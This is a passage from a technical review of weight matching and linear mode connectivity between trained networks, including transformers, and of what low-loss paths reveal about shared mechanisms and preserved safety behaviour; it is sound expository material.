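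Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the matching problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Their proof turns the quadratic assignment problem, an NP-hard problem in which one unknown permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a matrix, into a matching problem with two unknown permutations, P₁ and P₂. It adds a large multiple of the identity matrix to one of the given matrices and subtracts the same multiple from the other, which ensures that no optimal solution has P₁ ≠ P₂. A fast algorithm for matching would therefore also solve quadratic assignment quickly. The same argument rules out a general fast method for getting arbitrarily close to the optimum.

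#### One layer at a time

In practice they use coordinate descent, which improves one layer while holding the others still:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. At layer ℓ, compute the score matrix W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ. The first term compares the units' input weights and the second their output weights.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for that matrix and use the solution as the new P_ℓ.
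4. Repeat the passes until nothing changes.

The procedure must stop, because every change raises the total score and there are finitely many orderings. On one GPU, it took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, 33 seconds for the image classifier ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 widened 32 times. In a few trials on randomly reordered copies, it recovered the exact permutation within three or four passes.

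When Ainsworth and colleagues matched units in only one pass, the average of two ResNet50 models reached about 7% accuracy on the ImageNet test, compared with 51% after repeated passes. One of their small examples shows why. Two networks, A and B, each have two hidden layers of two units and compute roughly f(x) = x. Their first layers are identical, with weights 1 and 1.01, but A's later layers use only the first unit and B's only the second. A single sweep from the input onwards changes nothing, and the average of the two networks outputs about 0.5x. Coordinate descent also compares the output weights, so it swaps one network's units in both layers, and the average is then correct to within 1%.

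Even with repeated passes, the procedure can stop at a *local optimum*, an ordering where changing any single layer brings no improvement. This can happen even when one network is an exact copy of the other with its units reordered. For example, suppose network A has first-layer weights (1, 2), last-layer weights (1, 2), and a middle matrix that multiplies each unit's output by 10 without mixing units. Swapping the units in both hidden layers gives network B, which has outer weights (2, 1) and the same middle matrix.

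| Change to B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 + 200 + 4 = 208 |
| Swap the first hidden layer only | 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 |
| Swap the second hidden layer only | 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 |
| Swap both | 5 + 200 + 5 = 210 |

Coordinate descent starts at an objective value of 208 and would have to drop to 9 before reaching 210, so it stops where it began. For positive x both networks output 50x, but averaging their weights without matching the units gives a network that outputs 45x. One remedy is to optimise all the layers together. The two-model version of *C²M³* (2024) puts them in one objective and uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly optimises a linear approximation to that objective. The problem is still NP-hard, so this method can also miss the best answer.

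### Learning the match from the loss

Someone who wants to merge two networks cares about the loss of the average more than about distances between weights. The third method minimises that loss directly:

minimise L(½(Θ_A + π(Θ_B))) over all reorderings π

Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, because it needs small steps and there is no such thing as a slightly different permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues get around the difficulty with a *straight-through estimator*. They keep a freely adjustable set of weights, Θ̃, whose only role is to select a permutation:

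1. Set Θ̃ equal to Θ_A.
2. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to Θ̃.
3. Average the reordered B with A and compute the loss on a batch of training examples.
4. Compute the gradient as if Θ̃ had taken the place of the reordered B in that average, and use it to adjust Θ̃.
5. Return to step 2.

This method starts with the same answer as ordinary weight matching and refines it through training. Each step requires a forward and backward pass of the averaged network on training data and a new round of weight matching, so the method needs by far the most computation of the three. It gave the best results in the paper's tests, but by a fairly small margin.

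Other methods relax the permutation to any matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one, so a unit in A can correspond to a weighted mixture of units in B. The Sinkhorn procedure produces such a matrix by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, and gradients can pass through every step, as *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. Theus and colleagues found that these soft matrices often improved the model at the midpoint, but the matched B no longer computed quite the same function as the original. Any safety test of B would have to be rerun on the matched version.

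### What transformers need

A transformer has more kinds of weight symmetry than a plain feed-forward network, and each kind requires a separate search. Theus and colleagues combine three such searches.

The residual streams of two models, A and B, can be aligned with a single rotation or reflection O across all layers. For each model, a matrix R contains the weights that read from and write to the stream, and the best O minimises ‖R_A − R_B O‖². This is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, which has an exact formula, unlike the search for permutations across layers. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). If the decomposition of R_BᵀR_A is UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the stretch, then the best O is UVᵀ.

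For each pair of attention heads, one from A and one from B, the method adds the squared distance between their query–key products to the squared distance between their value–output products. It then solves a linear assignment problem to pair the heads so that the total of these sums is as small as possible. Weight matching pairs the feed-forward units as before, but the scores now depend on the rotation O, so the steps have to be repeated. In small image transformers, the result settled after about five rounds. When the method could only permute the residual stream, repeating the steps brought no significant improvement.

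According to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), TransFusion looks for permutations both between attention heads and within them. Another approach compares the heads' spectra, the lists of their singular values or eigenvalues, which reordering doesn't affect. Two heads that do different things can have the same spectrum, however, so matching spectra are evidence that two heads correspond, but not proof.

Theus and colleagues also have a learned version. It keeps one adjustable matrix for each permutation and one for the rotation, and converts each to the nearest valid permutation or rotation at every step. Training lowers the loss of a blend in which A's share varies at random between 40% and 60%. The barrier between image transformers vanished within one or two epochs (passes over the training data) when training started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 epochs when it didn't. Training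 left the permutations from weight matching essentially unchanged, and the gain came from adjusting the rotation, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees.

#### Shared keys and the best scale

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share a key head, so they have to rotate together. Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, solve one Procrustes problem per group for the shared key matrix and all of its query matrices, and another for the values and outputs. For each SwiGLU layer, they find a single permutation from the sum of three score matrices, one each for the gate, up and down projections.

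After the rotation they look for a scale α that multiplies the queries and divides the keys. Write Q₁ and K₁ for the weights of the reference model, and Q₂ and K₂ for the rotated weights of the other, with all the query heads of a group stacked in Q. The quantity to minimise is

‖Q₁ − αQ₂‖² + ‖K₁ − K₂/α‖²

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by α³ gives a quartic equation:

α⁴‖Q₂‖² − α³⟨Q₁, Q₂⟩ + α⟨K₁, K₂⟩ − ‖K₂‖² = 0

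As an example with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the reference model has query weight 2 and key weight 3, and the other model has 1 and 6. Both products are 6. The equation becomes α⁴ − 2α³ + 18α − 36 = 0. The solution α = 2 turns (1, 6) into (2, 3). The other real solution, near −2.62, leaves the weights far apart, so the distances for both solutions have to be compared to find the smaller one.

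Horoi and colleagues applied this to two descendants of Llama 3.1, Tulu3 and the official instruction-tuned model, before transferring reasoning skills between them. Llama models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), under which a general rotation of queries and keys changes the attention scores. The Procrustes step allows any rotation, so the matched Tulu3 may not compute exactly the same function as the original. The effect may be small for two models with a common ancestor, because the best rotation between them is probably close to the identity. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) finds that later training tends to preserve the correspondence between units. Anyone who needs the matched model to be equivalent to the original should still compare the outputs of the two.

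### Scale, sign and trained matchers

Rotating first and scaling second is a shortcut that may miss a better combination of the two, because the best rotation depends on how heavily the queries count relative to the keys, and changing α changes that balance. *Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders* (Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, which uses the same sequence.

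With ReLU units, one can remove the scale before matching by dividing each unit's input weights and bias by the length of its input weight vector and multiplying its output weights by that length. This turns the rescaled toy network, with input weights (10, −1) and output weights (0.2, 3), back into the original.

Units with tanh or sine activations can have their signs flipped instead. Boufalis and colleagues show how to find the best order and signs for a layer's units together, as long as the neighbouring layers stay fixed. Their method takes the absolute value of every score, solves the assignment problem, and then flips each unit whose chosen score was negative. For the scores [[−9, 2], [3, −1]], ordinary matching would swap the units, for a total of 5. Matching on absolute values leaves them in place and flips both, for a total of 10.

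The method can still get stuck in local optima. While a neighbouring layer is in the wrong order, a score can be negative even though no flip is needed. The method may then flip units in a copy that differs from the original only in the order of its units, and fail to match the two.

Several groups have trained a neural network to do the matching. DEEP-ALIGN, by Navon and colleagues, takes in two sets of weights and outputs a permutation for each layer. Its training pairs include reordered copies with added noise, whose correct permutations are known. Its design guarantees that reordering the units of an input network changes the output permutations correspondingly. For nearly all weights, DEEP-ALIGN provably recovers the exact permutation when one network is a reordered copy of the other. It must be trained separately for each network architecture, but about 100 example networks were enough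 for it to perform as well as a Sinkhorn method that optimises each pair individually.

In the same experiments, the older methods raised the average barrier between pairs of VGG16 image classifiers from 1.13 without matching to 2.07 with weight matching and 2.33 with activation matching.

Boufalis and colleagues avoid pairing units. Their encoder converts a network into a short code that is the same for every reordered or rescaled version of that network, and a decoder turns the code into one standard set of weights. After training, the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But the decoded network is a reconstruction, and on small image classifiers its accuracy differed from the original's by about one percentage point on average. The encoder that accounted for both order and scale did little better at merging than one that accounted only for order.

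### What weight matching lines up

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching hardly brings two networks closer together, even in cases where the loss barrier between them almost disappears. It shortened the distance by about 7% for the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet20, and by 18–20% for small feed-forward networks.

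Their explanation comes from the singular value decomposition. It splits a weight matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s, its singular value. Reordering units can turn the directions but cannot change the strengths. Across ten training runs the strengths in the hidden layers were almost the same anyway, so the networks differed mainly in their directions. The score that weight matching maximises is equal to

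Σ s_iᴬ s_jᴮ (u_iᴬ · P_ℓu_jᴮ)(v_iᴬ · P_{ℓ−1}v_jᴮ)

summed over all layers and all pairs of channels. Two channels of strength 10 count a hundred times as much as two of strength 1, so matching mostly lines up the strong ones. The signals that reach a hidden layer also lie largely along its strong input directions. Agreement there can keep an averaged network working while most of the other directions stay unmatched.

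Even the strong directions agree only partly after matching. For VGG11 and ResNet20, agreement reached at most about 0.2, where 1 is perfect, compared with nearly 0 without matching. Activation matching gave similar results. So if a model's response to an unusual request depends on a weak channel, matching may not have aligned that channel, even if it preserves average performance.

Learned matching with a Sinkhorn version of the straight-through method gave a small barrier for VGG11, but it didn't reduce the distance between the networks at all, and agreement between the strong directions was only 0.04. The method found an order in which the averaged network performs well, but that doesn't mean the paired units do the same job, so an auditor has little reason to trust the pairing when carrying a label from a unit in A to its partner in B. The transformer results of Theus and colleagues look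 more reassuring on this point, perhaps because their training began from weight matching and barely changed the permutations.

### Three or more models

Matching models in pairs can lead to contradictions. If we match model A to B, B to C and C to A in three separate searches, following a unit of A through the three matches may lead back to a different unit of A. Crisostomi points out that the errors build up along the way.

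*C²M³* ensures that pairings among several models are consistent by finding a permutation from each model to a shared reference order, which it calls a universe. It matches B to A by going from B to the universe and from there to A. When units are matched through a series of models and back to the first, each step into the universe cancels a step out of it, so every unit returns to its original position. The pairings can still be wrong even though they are consistent with one another.

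Ainsworth and colleagues instead match each model in turn to the average of the others until nothing changes, and have merged up to 32 small networks this way. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar scheme to compare many training runs. It describes each hidden unit by a list of its input and output weights, matches every run to an average network, recomputes the average and repeats.

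The simplest way to match more than two models is to match each of them to a single model, A. When Ito and colleagues did this with three networks, weight matching left the two networks matched only to A fairly well matched to each other too. The barrier between those two was higher after learned matching, which would be expected if each permutation had been tuned to the average of A and the network being matched.

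### Units with no counterpart

All of these methods assume that a unit in A has a partner in the same layer of B. Ainsworth and colleagues built a pair of networks for which this is false. Each network has two hidden layers of two units and recognises whether a point in a square has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and passes x₁ to the second layer, which tests it there. Network B tests x₁ first and x₂ second.

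| | First hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU(1 − x₁), ReLU(−x₂) |
| Network B | ReLU(x₁), ReLU(1 + x₂) |

Both networks output −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) on the whole square. Yet no unit in A's first layer computes the same thing as a unit in B's, and none of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier. These networks are artificial, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. But a matching algorithm would still pair every unit in A with one in B, because a permutation can't leave any out. The similarity of the units in each pair therefore needs to be checked.

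Some architectures allow few permutations of their units, which limits matching. One is ConvNeXt, an image model with which Ainsworth and colleagues had no success. GroupNorm, a normalisation step, also prevents units from being reordered freely because it divides them into groups by position.

A failed search is also weak evidence that no good match exists. The methods above examine only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so they may fail to match even two networks that are identical except for the order of their units.

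## When two trained networks can be joined by a low-loss path

Researchers usually judge a matching by the loss along the straight line between the two networks. Curved low-loss paths are much easier to find. For example, rescaling the first unit of the toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) by a factor of 100 preserves the function but creates a high loss barrier on the straight line between the original and rescaled networks. Gradually raising the factor from 1 to 100 gives a curved path between them, and every network along it computes f exactly.

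### From curves to straight lines

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. independently found low-loss curves between networks from separate training runs. Both groups kept the two trained networks fixed and adjusted the path between them until the loss along it was nearly constant. Garipov et al. called this *mode connectivity*, where a mode is a solution that training reaches.

A curved low-loss path between two networks is weak evidence that they are alike. In a space with millions of dimensions, a curve has many ways around a high-loss region that would block a straight line.

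Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with the examples in different random orders. The straight path between the finished copies had a loss barrier if they separated very early, but almost none if they separated later. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, the change comes about 3% of the way through training for the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and at about 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Checkpoints fine-tuned from one base model share far more training than that, which helps explain why averaging them usually works, although Ainsworth and colleagues cite a study in which even some fine-tuned models had barriers between them.

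Networks with no shared training were harder to join. Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the loss barriers between them arise from differences in the order of their units, and that after suitable reordering, most networks found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would have no barrier between them. This is the *single-basin conjecture*. A basin is a region of low loss with no barriers inside it.

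The 2021 paper's main evidence was statistical. Barriers between separately trained networks looked much like the barriers between one trained network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the two sets would also look alike if no reordering could remove some barriers. The one direct demonstration used a network with a single hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. The paper's search algorithm ran for days and lowered barriers only modestly.

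### Image classifiers

Faster matching methods let Ainsworth and colleagues test directly whether a low-loss path can join two trained networks. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts, matched their units, and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. For networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, all three of their matching methods removed the loss barrier. After weight matching, the networks in between had a lower test loss than either endpoint.

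On harder data, the result depended on width. ResNet-20 at its normal size still had a barrier on CIFAR-10 after matching. The barrier shrank as the layers became wider and reached zero at 32 times the normal width, which Ainsworth and colleagues describe as the first such demonstration for this kind of network. A network that wide has roughly a thousand times as many weights, because a layer's weight count grows with the square of its width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider models would do better there too.

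The training procedure also matters. Matching failed on networks early in training, and on some digit classifiers whose learning rate was too low (with SGD) or too high (with Adam, another optimiser). The two hand-built networks that test x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders are an extreme case, because their midpoint misclassifies a quarter of the square under all four orderings of the units. With the units in their original order, the first layer's weights cancel when averaged, so the midpoint outputs −1 everywhere and rejects every point. If we first swap the units in one network's first layer, the midpoint outputs −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and accepts all points with x₁ below x₂, which is half the square instead of the correct quarter. Swapping the second layer's units changes neither result.

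This doesn't refute the conjecture, because SGD did not produce those two networks. But it shows that the conjecture can't be proved from the architecture alone, since the same architecture contains good solutions that no reordering connects. Ainsworth and colleagues add that experiments can hardly refute the conjecture, since a failed search leaves most orderings untried.

### Transformers

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tested five versions of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights that learns to fill in missing words. The five models, which form ten pairs, had the same design but different random starts and data orders. Verma and Elbayad matched units between models by the correlation of their activations on about 100,000 sentences from books.

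With only the feed-forward units matched, the average barrier was 4.31. Matching the attention heads as well, and the entries within each head, lowered it to 3.71. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 3.71 means that the merged model typically gives the missing word about one-fortieth of the probability that the originals give it. The matching found some real correspondence, but the average correlation between paired units was still no higher than 0.3.

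The residual stream, which needs a single permutation for the whole model, was the hardest part to align. When Verma and Elbayad permuted only the residual stream, the loss barrier rose from 4.95 to between 7.3 and 9.4, depending on how they chose the permutation.

They also fine-tuned the five models on eight language-understanding tasks and merged the results. Matching lowered the barrier on six tasks, for example from 2.74 to 1.93 on recognising paraphrases, and raised it on the other two. On several tasks, the loss fell below that of both parents about 15% of the way from either end of the line, which the maximum loss along the line doesn't show.

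Theus and colleagues allowed the residual stream to rotate instead of only being reordered. They tested image transformers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and a pair of small GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. These are the barriers they measured on test data:

| Matching | Image, CIFAR-10 | Image, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
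| By activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| By weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the rotation. Learned matching with permutations alone leaves a clear barrier in every column. Allowing the stream to rotate removes the barrier for the image models. For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 means the midpoint gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability the original networks do. Without matching, that fraction is about one-seventieth to one-eightieth.

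All of these models are small. Each has six layers, and their listed dimensions imply about 3 million weights for the image transformers and 45 million for the language models. The language result also comes from a single pair of models. Theus and colleagues call for tests on larger and more current language models. Results at these sizes are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

The learned rotation is also flexible, because a rotation of a 256-dimensional stream has 32,640 independent angles, which the method adjusts to lower the loss of the averaged model. The zero barrier is real, since the rotated model computes the same function as before and the measurement used test images. But it shows that some rotation removes the barrier, which is weaker than showing that the two models were already nearly the same up to symmetry.

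In another experiment, Theus and colleagues matched image transformers whose streams had 256 and 512 dimensions. Even with learned matching, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model and stayed low only on the part of the line closer to the larger one.

### One matching per pair, or one for all

These experiments test two networks at a time. A set of networks has *weak linear connectivity* if, for every pair, some permutation of one network's neurons removes the loss barrier to the other. It has *strong linear connectivity* if each network can be given one fixed permutation that leaves no barrier between any two networks in the set. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* introduced this distinction.

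Suppose two-unit networks A and B connect only in their present order, and so do B and C, but A and C connect only if we swap the units of one of them. Every pair connects under some ordering, so weak connectivity holds. Strong connectivity fails because keeping A connected to B and B to C requires swapping the units of all three networks or none, and neither choice connects A to C. A low-loss path from A to C still exists, but it has to bend at B.

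Only the strong version would justify thinking of all solutions as lying in one basin, and only it guarantees that three or more networks can be merged. According to the paper, people often misquote the formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues as the weak version. The formal conjecture implies the strong version if reordering the units of an SGD solution always gives another SGD solution.

As of 2024, the paper found little evidence for strong connectivity. Its own test trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, that barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when A and B were matched directly. The matching algorithms may be the reason, since they look for a good order for one pair at a time. Ainsworth and colleagues successfully merged up to 32 small networks,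 which suggests that a common order exists in easy cases.

The same paper found good evidence for an intermediate claim, that a single permutation can align two networks throughout training. It trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, found a permutation that matched the finished networks, and applied it to checkpoints saved during training. With this permutation, the barrier was 3 to 8 percentage points of classification error at every stage, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without matching. Matching the early checkpoints directly worked badly, because weight matching relies on large weights that appear only later in training.

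The permutation also worked for networks it had not been fitted to. These included copies that branched off from either run after about the first five epochs and finished training with different data orders, as well as pruned versions of the two networks. A computationally intensive procedure had identified which of A's weights could be deleted without losing accuracy, and the permutation mapped that list onto B's weights. With only about 7% of its weights left, B could still be retrained to full accuracy.

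Someone comparing a family of checkpoints may therefore need to compute a matching between two runs only once. However, the experiments did not include fine-tuning on new data, which safety tuning usually involves.

### What symmetry proves about the set of solutions

Any claim about how all solutions connect requires a proof, because experiments can test only particular networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) gives such proofs for networks simple enough that symmetry describes every solution.

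A network with three layers of one weight each and no activation functions outputs w₃w₂w₁x. If the target output is x, a perfect solution needs w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂), so each pair of nonzero values for w₁ and w₂ gives exactly one solution. The solutions therefore correspond to the plane of pairs (w₁, w₂) with its two axes removed, which leaves four separate quadrants. To get from one quadrant to another, w₁ or w₂ must pass through zero, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is high.

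A skip connection that carries the input past the first two layers changes the output to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1)x. The condition becomes w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂ + 1), which is undefined only on the curve w₁w₂ = −1. This curve is a hyperbola with two branches, so removing it leaves three regions instead of four. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain why networks with skip connections work so well, but leave the question to future work.

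For l square matrices of any size, with inputs and targets of full rank, the solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces. All but one of the matrices can be any invertible matrices, and they determine the last. Each free matrix has a positive or negative determinant, which can't change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix has no inverse and the network can't fit the data.

Swapping two hidden units multiplies a determinant by −1, so if each layer has at least two units, reordering them can bring any solution into the same piece as any other. All solutions of such a network are therefore connected up to permutation. This resembles the single-basin conjecture, but the theorem concerns curves rather than straight lines. Zhao and colleagues also derive examples in which the barrier on the straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily high. The same is true of the rescaled toy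 network, because its midpoint output keeps growing with the factor. Zhao and colleagues also show that when a symmetry relates two solutions, the curve it traces can be used to bound the barrier, because a curve that bends little stays close to the straight line.

Theorems about networks with ReLU units need strong assumptions. Nguyen (2021) proved that good solutions form one connected set if a layer has more units than there are training examples, but no language model has a layer nearly that wide. Ferbach and colleagues proved that two-layer networks trained with SGD have linear mode connectivity with high probability after their hidden units are reordered, if the networks are wide enough.

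### Very wide networks that need no matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged networks 16 times their normal width, or 32 times for ResNet-20, without matching them first. The averages were nearly as accurate as the originals. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for the benefit of width, which is that a wider layer has more possible orderings and so is more likely to have a good one. The table gives the barriers at the midpoint, in both percentage points of accuracy and loss, after a correction explained below.

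| Network and data | Accuracy barrier, unmatched | Accuracy barrier, matched by weights | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Feed-forward, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

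In three of the four rows, the barrier is lower without matching. This is poor evidence that matching does harm, because the results vary so much from one merge to the next. According to an appendix to the paper, matching tends to lower the barrier at every width. Shuffling the units at random before averaging is a better test of whether their order matters. At the largest widths, shuffling made almost no difference.

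#### Why the average still works

A wider version of the toy network shows how this is possible. Give it four hidden units, and let network A use only the first two and network B only the last two:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 2, 3) |
| Average | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1.5, 1, 1.5) |

A and B both compute f, but the averaged network computes exactly half of f. It outputs 4 instead of 8 at x = 4, and 6 instead of 12 at x = −4. Averaging halves both layers of A, so A contributes a quarter of its original output. B also contributes a quarter, and together they give half of f. If A and B computed different functions, the averaged network would output a quarter of their sum. Apart from the scale, it is an *ensemble*, which runs several models and averages their outputs.

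Ito and colleagues generalise this to L layers. If the merged network takes a fraction λ of its weights from A and the rest from B, its output is

λ^L f_A(x) + (1−λ)^L f_B(x)

The proof covers networks without biases and requires two conditions. Each network's weights must map the other network's activations to zero, and applying ReLU to the mixture must give the same result as applying it to the two parts separately and then combining them. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, but wider networks came closer. At the largest widths, the merged model's final scores pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's.

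Merging shrinks the scores, which lowers the model's confidence. Suppose two four-layer classifiers both give the right class a score of 8 and the only other class a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into a confidence above 99.9%. The merged model's scores are 1 and 0, which give a confidence of only 73%. It still predicts the right class, but its loss is much higher. Ito and colleagues therefore rescale the merged model's scores by a constant, a step known as temperature correction. They chose the constant using 20% of the test data and measured the loss on the other 80%. Without this correction, the merged model's loss stayed above that of the originals, even at widths where its accuracy matched theirs.

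#### How far the result reaches

In these wide networks most units output almost nothing on any input, and the few active ones are seldom at the same positions in both networks. Ito and colleagues attribute this partly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. When the penalty was reduced to a thirtieth of its usual strength, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. An appendix reports the opposite trend in sufficiently wide models, with smaller barriers under weaker decay, so the role of weight decay remains unclear. The optimiser also matters, since clear barriers remained in every case except the digit classifier under Sophia, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

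All these experiments used fairly simple image classifiers. The unmatched BERT and GPT-2 pairs had barriers above 4, so those language models were not wide enough, or not sparse enough, for the effect to appear.

Bürgin and colleagues note that some networks with built-in asymmetry also connect without matching their units, because units at the same position serve the same function in every run. By contrast, averaging works in the very wide networks because units at the same position rarely both serve a function.

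### What a barrier is evidence of

A low barrier is direct evidence that the networks along the line perform well on the data used to measure it. That is useful to someone who wants to merge two models, but a low barrier is much weaker evidence that the models are similar.

The loss barrier between two networks gives no information about inputs outside the data used to measure it, such as harmful requests. For example, changing the second output weight of the toy network f from 3 to 0 changes its output on every negative input, but the barrier between the two versions is zero when measured on positive inputs.

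A low barrier can also occur when the units don't correspond. Matched networks can be averaged because their weights are close in the directions that matter most, while averaging works for very wide networks because their weights are largely unrelated. Ito and colleagues argue that these explanations are incompatible, but either mechanism can produce a barrier near zero. Measuring the barrier again after randomly shuffling one network's units can help distinguish them. If the barrier stays low, the matching was not responsible, and the low barrier is no evidence that the paired units serve the same function.

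Before matching, a high barrier is almost no evidence that two networks compute different things, since the toy network and its swapped copy compute the same function and have a barrier of 6.5. After matching, it is somewhat stronger evidence, but it can still have other causes. The search may have missed the right permutation, or the right transformation may have been a rotation that the search did not allow, as with the image transformers whose barrier fell from 0.45 to 0.00. The averaged network may only need its scores rescaled. If the networks use batch normalisation, which standardises activations using stored statistics, those statistics have to be recomputed after averaging because the old ones no longer match the activations.

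Subtracting the average of the two endpoint losses can also mislead. If those losses are 0.5 and 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.1, even when every network between the endpoints has a lower loss than both.

A barrier is also an average over examples, so large failures on a few examples can barely change it. If a merged model's loss rises by 2 on one request in a thousand and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.002. Ainsworth and colleagues ask whether merging makes models forget rare examples, and Verma and Elbayad recommend testing merged models thoroughly before use. For a safety-tuned model, the rare examples may be the requests it was tuned to refuse, so the merged model needs separate tests on those requests.

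## Whether a low-loss path implies the same internal mechanism

If two models share their alignment, they should treat new requests alike, including kinds of request that nobody has tested. Equal test scores don't establish this, because two models can reach the same answers by relying on different features of the input. A low-loss path between the models would be useful evidence if it showed that they rely on the same features, since loss on ordinary data is easy to measure. Two early studies tested whether it does, one on image classifiers and one on text classifiers.

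### Image classifiers with a planted cue

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's mechanism by the input changes that don't affect its performance. It treats each input as the product of independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An *intervention* sets one attribute to a random value and leaves the others unchanged. A model is *invariant* to an intervention if its average loss stays the same, and two models are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same set of interventions.

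This definition of mechanistic similarity is weaker than its name suggests because it ignores hidden units. The toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) and the network 2x + 5·ReLU(−x) count as mechanistically similar because they compute the same function, even though they do so by different steps. Two models that both use the background also count as similar, even if one uses it slightly and the other heavily. The definition is still useful to someone who relies on a model's refusals, because they want to know which changes to a request would change the response.

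Lubana and colleagues compared networks trained on plain CIFAR-10 photographs with networks trained on the same photographs with a small box added, in a position that depended on the class. Networks tend to learn the simplest useful feature, so those trained with the box learned to use its position and largely ignored the object. Both kinds of network classify photographs with the box correctly, but only those trained with the box fail when it moves to a random place.

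No straight low-loss path joined the two kinds of network, even after matching, but a gently curved path was easy to find. A proposition in the paper, proved for smooth activation functions, explains why. If every layer has at least one unit more than it needs to fit the data, a continuous zero-loss path joins any two perfect solutions, whatever features they use. A curved path is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism. The curved paths kept the loss low only on the kind of image used to find them, not on altered images.

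The paper conjectures that two solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture lets a straight low-loss path connect them. Fine-tuning experiments gave this some support. After further training on box-free photographs at a small or medium learning rate, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its earlier self and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two and the network stopped relying on the box.

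Lubana and colleagues then tried to create a barrier on purpose. Their method fine-tunes on 2,500 box-free photographs while pushing up the loss on the straight line back to the original network. A second term pulls together the network's internal representations of each class with and without the box. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 when 60% of the original training photographs had the box:

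| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with both extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Right box, wrong object | 83.4% | 8.8% |

The first row shows almost no sign of the difference in the other rows. In the last row, a high score means the network answers using only the box.

The barrier term's contribution to the improvement varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with a random cue was 36.5% with the barrier term alone and 17.5% with the other term alone. On CIFAR-10, either term alone gave about 69%. On a third dataset, which joins each photograph to a picture of clothing as the cue, the barrier term alone produced a network that scored 74% without the cue and 40% with the correct one. This network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the correct answer,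 so the barrier did come with a different mechanism, but not the intended one.

### Which way the inference runs

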